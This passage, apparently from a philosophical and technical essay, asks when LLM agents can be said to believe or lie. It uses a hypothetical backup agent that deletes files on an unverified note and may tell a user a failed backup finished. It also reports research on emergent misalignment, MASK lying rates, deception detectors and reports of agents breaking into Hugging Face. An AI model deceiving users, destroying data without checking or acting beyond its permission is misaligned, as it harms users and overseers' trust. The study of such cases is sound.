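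Keeling and Street go further and argue that the characters really have beliefs. They imagine Roberta, a kind and polite person, playing a Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. Another player who predicted the Queen's moves from Roberta's own opinions would keep getting them wrong, so he has to track what the Queen believes and wants. Keeling and Street think a user and a model sustain a character together in a similar way. This character differs from Frodo Baggins, who can't answer new questions because the novel is finished, and from the volleyball in *Cast Away*, whose replies Tom Hanks's character has to make up by himself.

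But we can also predict the Queen's behavior by attributing beliefs only to Roberta. She believes that a ruthless queen would scold the bard, and she wants to play the part well. Similarly, a model could represent what Aristotle would say without there being an Aristotle who believes it. An interpretationist who also attributes beliefs to the character would have to show that this improves the predictions.

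### Personas inside the network

Beckmann and Butlin think some of the characters a model plays are stable and recur, and they reserve the word "persona" for these. They cite evidence from models' internal activations. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The training seems to move the model's activations along a "persona vector", a direction that corresponds to a character trait. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, including an analyst and a ghost. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, but it took 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main direction ran from the helpful assistant to figures such as ghosts and demons.

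A long conversation about a model's inner experience can push it towards a persona, which Chalmers calls "Aura", that claims to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation with Qwen 3 32B and edited the numbers the model had stored during its own turns, moving them about 15% towards the assistant persona. They then asked ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the persona evidently persists partly through these stored numbers.

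They draw two possible views from this evidence. On the instance-persona view, a new mind begins when a conversation passes from the assistant to Aura. Awkwardly, Aura would then start with access to everything the assistant had learned about the backup. On the model-persona view, Aura is a single mind that reappears whenever a conversation with that model brings out the persona.

The model-persona view has trouble with the two copies of the agent. Both play the helpful assistant, so one mind would believe both that the backup finished and that it failed. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because she has had different experiences. But a person who changes her mind stops acting on the old belief, while one copy of the agent deletes the old files and the other keeps them. The view also requires sharp boundaries between personas, and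 there is still little evidence for them.

### When a character asserts what the model would deny

Suppose a user asks the agent to speak as Aristotle, and it says that the Sun orbits the Earth. The proposals differ on who, if anyone, believes this.

| Proposed holder of beliefs | Does it believe that the Sun orbits the Earth? |
|---|---|
| The model | No, since it denies this in almost every other conversation |
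| The conversation or thread | Only if the claim also guides what the agent does in the rest of the conversation |
| A persona | Only if the model has taken on a deep and stable persona, not just a role |
| A character, according to Shanahan and colleagues | The character does, but only within the role-play |
| A character, according to Keeling and Street | Yes, if attributing the belief to the character helps to predict the conversation |

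*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested how deeply such roles affect a model, using ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. Prompts alone got Llama 3.3 70B to adopt the identities every time but barely changed a truth probe's readings of its activations. The researchers also trained the model in different ways, then presented a false claim as its own answer and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the table, a shift of 1 would move a claim's probe reading from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

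| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer training on the character's values and outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is imperfect. After the lightest training, the model stood by 65% of the period's true beliefs, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. It often withdrew a false claim while still speaking in character, as an actor might if asked a factual question during a play, whereas the longer training produced something closer to belief.

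Lampinen and colleagues got a different result with Gemma 3 27B, whose probe readings reversed on the subject of the role-play. They took their readings from the model's own "yes" or "no", while the study of historical figures took them mainly from statements in the user's turn. This difference could matter because Beckmann and Butlin found that the assistant's persona was active only while the model was writing. But the historical study got similar results when it moved the statements to the model's turn, so their placement probably doesn't fully explain the different results. The two studies also used different models and kinds of role.

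Lampinen and colleagues attribute the reversal to role-play, but Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model represents truth relative to a persona, which would make the persona a better candidate for the holder of the belief. Both interpretations predict the same probe reading, so, as with the core-beliefs study, a practical task outside the role would be a better test.

### The branching experiment

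Smolin and Wilder measured how much a belief depends on the individual run when the model and the evidence stay the same. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each of the three domains in their main study. For each case, they did the following:

1. They asked the model how likely the event was and told it to explain its reasoning, without requiring a number.
2. They repeated this to get five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case.
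3. They made five copies of the conversation after each piece of reasoning and asked every copy for a probability.

This gave 25 probabilities per case, or 750 for each model in each domain. About half of the variance within a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. To see what this means, suppose the average answers after different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 0.10, and answers after the same piece also vary around their average by 0.10. The share due to the reasoning is then

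0.10² / (0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.5.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 of the earlier questions after each one. They again used some of the answers to predict the others. Answers from a different run on the same case predicted the results better than chance, but usually less well, and sometimes much less well, than answers that followed the same reasoning.

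So two runs of a model have similar but not identical beliefs about a case. The figure of one half describes only the disagreement between answers about the same case, which could be small. It also probably understates how far working agents can diverge, because every run here had the same evidence, while the two copies of the backup agent had read different files. But a piece of reasoning might already contain a verdict such as "very unlikely", and the later answers might just repeat it. The experiment can't show whether a run has formed a belief or is copying a claim from its own context.

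The other half of the variance arose after the reasoning was complete, so even a single conversation does not determine an exact number. That is a weak reason to attribute the belief to something smaller than the conversation, because a person might also say 60% now and 65% a minute later without having changed her mind.

### Matching beliefs to believers

General knowledge can be attributed to the model itself. If a model treats Paris as the capital of France in nearly every new conversation, whatever the wording or its role, it is reasonable to say that the model believes it. The same applies to the expectation that backups usually finish, if it passes similar tests. Chalmers's point that models don't change during a conversation is not an objection here, because beliefs of this kind don't need to change during one.

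A conclusion about last night's backup belongs to the run that reached it. If one copy of a model deletes the files and another doesn't, we can explain the difference by saying that the first copy read the note and believed the backup had finished. If the software switches models partway through and the new model keeps relying on the backup, we can attribute the belief to the thread. A later session that has only inherited the note has a claim, which it may or may not come to believe.

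Claims an agent makes in character belong to the character, at least until the agent acts on them outside the role. Suppose a user asks for a status report in the voice of a pirate, and the pirate says the backup is safe aboard. If the agent then checks the backup before deleting anything, only the pirate was sure it was safe. If the agent deletes the files because the pirate said the backup was safe, the agent itself relied on the claim during that run. Shanahan and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about agents that can send email or use a bank account, noting that a person who loses real money gets little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part.

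## How should people record and report what an agent believes?

A later session of the backup agent inherits only what earlier sessions saved. To use those notes well, it has to know which entries record events, which repeat what somebody wrote, and which are an earlier session's conclusions. Suppose session 14 started the backup at 2 a.m. and wrote "Nightly backup finished." a minute later, without waiting for it to finish, and session 15 drew a conclusion from that note. A useful record would keep the start of the backup, session 14's note, and session 15's conclusion separate.

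| Kind of entry | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Event | At 02:00 session 14 started the backup, and at 02:01 it wrote a note | The software's own log |
| Claim | "Nightly backup finished." | Session 14's note, which nobody has checked |
| Conclusion | The backup probably finished (0.967) | Session 15, from that note alone |

The software should write the event log, because an agent may misreport what it did. The log stays correct even if the backup failed. The one-minute gap shows why the note is weak evidence. If the claim turns out to be false, an engineer can find every conclusion that depended on it. *Personal Systems* has no word for conclusions, the entries an agent is most likely to mistake for evidence in a later session. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, also recommends recording how long an entry stays valid, whether it conflicts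 with another, and what it later influenced.

Some engineers call such stored conclusions beliefs. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the word for commitments that rest on evidence and guide later action, without claiming that models believe things as people do. They also warn that an early error can be stored in memory as an assumption and later look like corroboration.

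### Counting one note twice

Suppose session 15 copies the note into a summary without its source, and session 16 finds both files and treats them as separate reports. Reading the note raised the odds that the backup finished from 9 to 1 to 29.4 to 1 (0.967), which means multiplying them by about 3.27. Counting the summary as new evidence multiplies them by 3.27 again:

29.4 × 3.27 ≈ 96, and 96 / 97 ≈ 0.990.

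Session 16 has become more confident without any new evidence. The summary should leave the odds unchanged, just as a status file that only repeats the note should. This mistake can affect whether the agent checks. Session 16 would skip a one-second query if it rated losing the files less than 96 times as bad as the delay, but the correct threshold is about 29.

Engineers have long known about this problem. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) uses the term "data incest" for reused information that people or machines mistake for independent evidence. Some current memory software could make this mistake. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) describes a typical system that raises its confidence in a fact by 0.1 for each observation that reinforces it. Three copies of the same observation would raise its confidence in a claim from 0.7 to 1 unless something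 identified them as copies.

Counting each source only once prevents double counting but can discard real evidence. If session 14 had looked at the backup twice, an hour apart, its second report would have added some evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured how well models handle such cases. Each of two sources gave three reports, and each report was 65% likely to be correct. Three agreeing reports from a source were worth one report if they were copies, three if their errors were independent, and 1.70 and 1.27 in two intermediate conditions. The prompt contained all the figures needed to calculate these values.

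Shao and colleagues found that, without special instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. When told to use only the earliest report from each source, both models did so in all 744 cases where the reports were independent, and their answers became less accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copies of a report about as much weight as 2.9 separate reports, so the same rule improved its answers when the reports were copies. A strong model can therefore avoid double counting, but it needs a record of where the reports came from to determine how they depend on one another.

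Such a record has little effect on some models. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models with false claims about invented people. A small model, phi4, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Telling it that all three were reprints of one story lowered this only to 82%, a statistically insignificant change. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% after three identical reports but none when told that they had one source.

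Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to mislead when reports were worded differently. With no information about sources, it accepted all the claims after three such reports. This is a problem because agents usually reword notes when they summarise them. Comparing the texts afterwards may not reveal the copying. When Metales and colleagues had language models rewrite 200 news articles, their similarity detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals. The software should therefore save a link to the source when the agent makes the copy.

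### Keeping the doubt in the claim

Memory software can also remove words that express doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into short facts. Both products turned a tentative remark about Alice's promotion into a flat statement that she was an administrator every time. An agent that controlled access to a system then relied on the statement, although Alice was only allowed to view files.

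The wording of the stored claim greatly affected how often the models wrongly granted requests. When it read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. This fell to between 0 and 40% with "Alice is probably an admin", and to at most 1% with the phrase "recorded but never verified". Adding a separate "unverified" label to a flat statement from mem0 worked less well, and the models still granted 28% to 52% of requests, compared with 72% without the label. Telling the models to distrust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

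Giving the agent a staff directory to check solved the problem in the three models that Kwon tested this way, which granted the legitimate requests and refused the others. The tests used small sets of constructed cases, and the directory was always right, so they don't show what happens when the directory is wrong too. For the backup, the results suggest that storing "Session 14 wrote that the backup finished but did not wait for it to end" and giving the agent the query tool is safer than storing "Backup finished [unverified]".

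Repeated rewriting can damage even correct notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved a set of reasoning puzzles without any memory, but failed 46% of them after building a memory from the correct solutions. On 19 of these puzzles, accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round when the model updated its memory after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once. This is a good reason to keep original entries unchanged. The system described in *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) does this, storing source evidence before deriving any facts from it.

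Storing conclusions separately from evidence is not enough if the agent reads the conclusions first. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) presents a memory system that separates facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries and opinions. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), the system consults opinions and summaries before raw facts when it reflects, and writes new beliefs back into its store of opinions. Unless each opinion keeps its link to the evidence, an agent that works this way could treat an earlier conclusion as a reason for a new one.

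### Belief Engine

Engineers can also take the updating out of the model's hands. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, did this for agents that debate propositions such as "We should introduce compulsory voting". After each message, the system does the following:

1. A language model extracts the arguments and marks each one as for (p = 1) or against (p = −1) the proposition.
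2. The system gives each argument a strength s between 0 and 1. If a new argument closely resembles an earlier one on the same side, only the stronger of the two stays active.
3. A program calculates the agent's stance from all the active arguments.
4. The debating model receives the stance and a selection of arguments, and writes its reply to match.

The stance S runs from −1 (against) to 1 (for):

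L = Σ p ln(1 + sγ), and S = 2 / (1 + e^(−L)) − 1.

For arguments the agent hears during the debate, γ is a setting called uptake, which controls how easily new evidence shifts its position. For arguments the agent started with, γ is called anchoring and controls how strongly it holds its initial position.

Suppose we treat the backup note as an argument with a strength of 0.8, set uptake to 0.4 and start with no earlier arguments. Then L = ln(1.32) and the stance is 0.14. If the engine counted five copies separately, L would be 5 ln(1.32) and the stance would be 0.60, but the duplicate check prevents this. When Yang and colleagues repeated equivalent evidence three or five times, the stance did not change.

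However, the check looks for similar claims, and similar claims can have different sources. If the backup system returned "Nightly backup finished.", the engine would probably set aside either that result or the note, even though the result is new evidence. To distinguish a copy from a confirmation, the engine would need a record of where each claim came from. It currently records only whether an argument was there at the start or came from the agent or its opponent.

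The settings worked as intended. An agent running on GPT-4o mini began strongly in favour of compulsory voting, at about 0.93. After 15 rounds of counter-arguments, its stance was 0.81 with low uptake and −0.49 with high uptake. These runs used an earlier version of the engine, in which setting an argument aside did not undo its effect on the stance. The newer version recalculates the stance from the active arguments, and an agent's notes should work the same way. If an engineer discredits session 14's note, every figure that depended on it should change.

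Yang and colleagues also replayed the evidence people received in 2,495 records from online discussions. The engine predicted their final opinions only slightly better than assuming nobody had changed their mind (a typical error of 0.466 instead of 0.489). The improvement was much larger for people who had moved in the direction of the evidence (0.395 instead of 0.718), but the researchers could identify this group only after seeing how everyone's opinions had changed.

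None of this shows what the language model believes, because the program calculates the stance and passes it to the model. Yang and colleagues treat the model's own updating as a separate question. An engineer who quotes the stance in an incident report is reporting the program's calculation, and she still has to check whether the agent acted on it.

### Does a link to the source change what agents do?

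Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. Their agents learned short lessons from earlier tasks, and some of the lessons were wrong. The record of one run, for example, contradicted the lesson drawn from it, that a household task ends once an object is next to a lit lamp. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to an explanation of why the run succeeded or failed and to the full record of the run.

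Across eight sets of tasks, agents scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the lessons and links. Memory sometimes made agents fail tasks they usually solved without it. This happened in 6.5% of cases with the lessons alone and 4.5% with both. In the text-based tasks, agents opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

Only the agents with links had instructions to look at the source when a lesson lacked detail, came from a failed run or conflicted with another lesson, so the improvement is due to the links and the instructions together. The memories were also advice on how to do a task, whereas the backup note is a claim about one night. But the same instructions would suit the backup agent, which could follow the note's link to the log and see that session 14 had waited only a minute.

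### When is a false statement a lie?

An incident report may also have to state whether the agent lied. *The MASK Benchmark* defines lying as stating something that differs from what one believes, intending someone to accept it as true. If the backup failed and the agent wants the user to accept its answer, whether it lied depends on whether that answer differs from what it believes.

| | Agent tells the user it finished | Agent tells the user it failed |
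|---|---|---|
| Agent believes it finished | Honest mistake | Lie that happens to be true |
| Agent believes it failed | Lie | Honest and correct |

To tell a lie from a mistake, researchers have to find out what the model believes separately from what it asserts. The benchmark's 1,500 examples each concern a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. In one conversation, the model has a reason to state something false, perhaps because it is writing a press statement. In others, the researchers ask about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Another model reads the answers and extracts the value each one gives. If the neutral answers agree and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count that answer as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, they count the model as having no belief.

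The researchers tested 30 models from early 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). If the researchers had only counted false statements, they could have mistaken the gain in knowledge for a gain in honesty.

This method works best for facts that a model learned in training, which should be available in every conversation. An agent's belief about last night's backup depends on its context, so asking in a new conversation would not reveal it. One of the benchmark's six categories has the same difficulty, because its prompts supply private facts and encourage the model to mislead the user about them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this category has no neutral questions because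 the facts are already in the context. But Sutradhar and Roger found that models can use a fact from their prompt while showing internal signs of disbelief, so an answer counted as a lie in this category may contradict the prompt without contradicting what the model believes.

### Role-play, reflexes and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deception. In one benchmark prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked who would write such prompts, it often guessed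 an AI safety researcher. It nearly always dropped the assigned character when they told it to stop role-playing.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen was sincere. A researcher who had compared that claim with what Gemini normally says about itself would have called it a lie.

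Even a real attempt to mislead may be a learned habit rather than a strategy based on what the other party thinks. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs to go out, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door, with no idea what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and would play differently if the opponent could see her cards. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation in this way to find out which kind of deception a model is using.

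These objections are stronger against labels for single answers than against the benchmark's overall comparison of models, so anyone writing an incident report, which covers a single case, has to take them seriously. Models may also not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks them, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Reading the agent's written reasoning can help, since an agent that writes "the user must not find out" has made its intention fairly clear. The absence of such a sentence proves little, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives an answer.

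Suppose the agent's query returns an error and the agent then tells the user that the backup finished. An engineer could copy the context from just before that message and run several versions of it.

| Change | If the agent was deceiving the user | If it writes "finished" out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| A different person asks neutrally what the query returned | May report the error | May report the error |
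| The user has already seen the error | Admits the failure | Still writes that the backup finished |
| The agent has to choose whether to start another backup | May start one | Could do either |

The second row is the most useful because it changes only what the user knows. The last row may show what the agent believes without anyone having to ask. If the agent starts another backup while telling the user that the old one finished, it probably believed the old one had failed.

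Such tests would still be needed even if agents were trained to report their beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An agent could instead learn to give the answers that its evaluators would judge to be true. If the evaluators always checked reports against a status page, an agent that predicted what the page would show would earn the same rewards as an honest one until the page was wrong. Training may still make honesty more likely.

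### Are denials of sentience sincere?

Most models deny that they are sentient, but training may have taught them to deny it regardless of what they believe. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested this possibility with truth probes. The January version of their study covered small models, and the July version covers open models with up to 120 billion parameters. They asked the models roughly 50 general questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, and asked the same questions about humans and about language models in general.

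A probe that only predicted the model's next word would always agree with the model's denials. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby trained their probes partly on cases in which the model had instructions to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth. They also included questions about dangerous knowledge that models probably have but may deny having, such as how to make illegal drugs. The models said that humans are conscious but denied being conscious themselves, and the probes gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful.

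The result makes it less likely that these models secretly believe they are sentient. It doesn't show that they aren't sentient, because a sincere belief can be false, and training a model to deny sentience could also have made it believe the denial. Likewise, if a probe had found that a model believed it was sentient, that would not have shown that it was, since the model could have picked up the idea from science fiction.

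The evidence about what the models believe also has gaps. Researchers can test a probe on questions with known answers, such as whether humans bruise, but they have no known answers about whether a model is sentient. The standard prompt told each model that it was a language model and asked for only "Yes" or "No", so an undecided model could not say so in words. Kaiser and Enderby also discuss an experiment by Berg and colleagues that seems to conflict with the probe results. Suppressing internal features linked to deception and role-play made Llama 3.3 70B more likely to claim that it was conscious. The two results may be compatible, because that experiment changed the model's internal state, while the probes only read it.

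### What would the agent have done if it had known better?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), the agents found a way to build a kind of message board, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called them a "civilization". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth found Patel's account "dangerously misleading" because it described technical systems in human language. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026), Salvaggio objects more broadly to how the industry uses intentions to explain what models do.

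The philosopher Raphaël Millière proposed a way to test descriptions of the same agents one at a time. He suggested that attributing a belief to them is justified if it predicts what they would have done had they known better. Suppose someone reports that some agents broke into a website because they believed their operators had authorised it. This implies they would have stayed out if they had known they had no permission. Engineers can tell copies of the agents that they have no permission and see what they do. If the copies break in anyway, the explanation is wrong. It is much harder to work out what calling the agents a civilization predicts.

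A copy might stop during the test merely because a word such as "unauthorised" triggers caution, so the engineers should convey the same information in several ways and include a control message that uses similar words but leaves the permission in place. Passing the test would not show that the agents had any experiences, so it only partly answers Seth. Defining "believed" in a report can reduce the risk of misleading readers.

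In the backup case, an engineer could rerun session 16 from just before the deletion, with and without the error from the backup system. Suppose the agent deletes the files in 19 of 20 runs without the error and in 1 of 20 with it. She could then write: "Session 16 deleted the files because it believed that the backup had finished. It had read one unverified note and a copy of that note, and it did not run the query. 'Believed' here means that it relied on the backup having finished and would probably have stopped if it had seen the error." She should name the session because other runs of the same model may have reached a different conclusion.

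If the copies delete the files in 19 of 20 runs either way, she should leave the belief out. It would be more accurate to write, "Session 16 deleted the files without checking the backup, and copies of the agent did the same in reruns, even after seeing the error." Her colleagues would also learn from this that correcting the note won't prevent another deletion, and that the software should block the command until a query succeeds.
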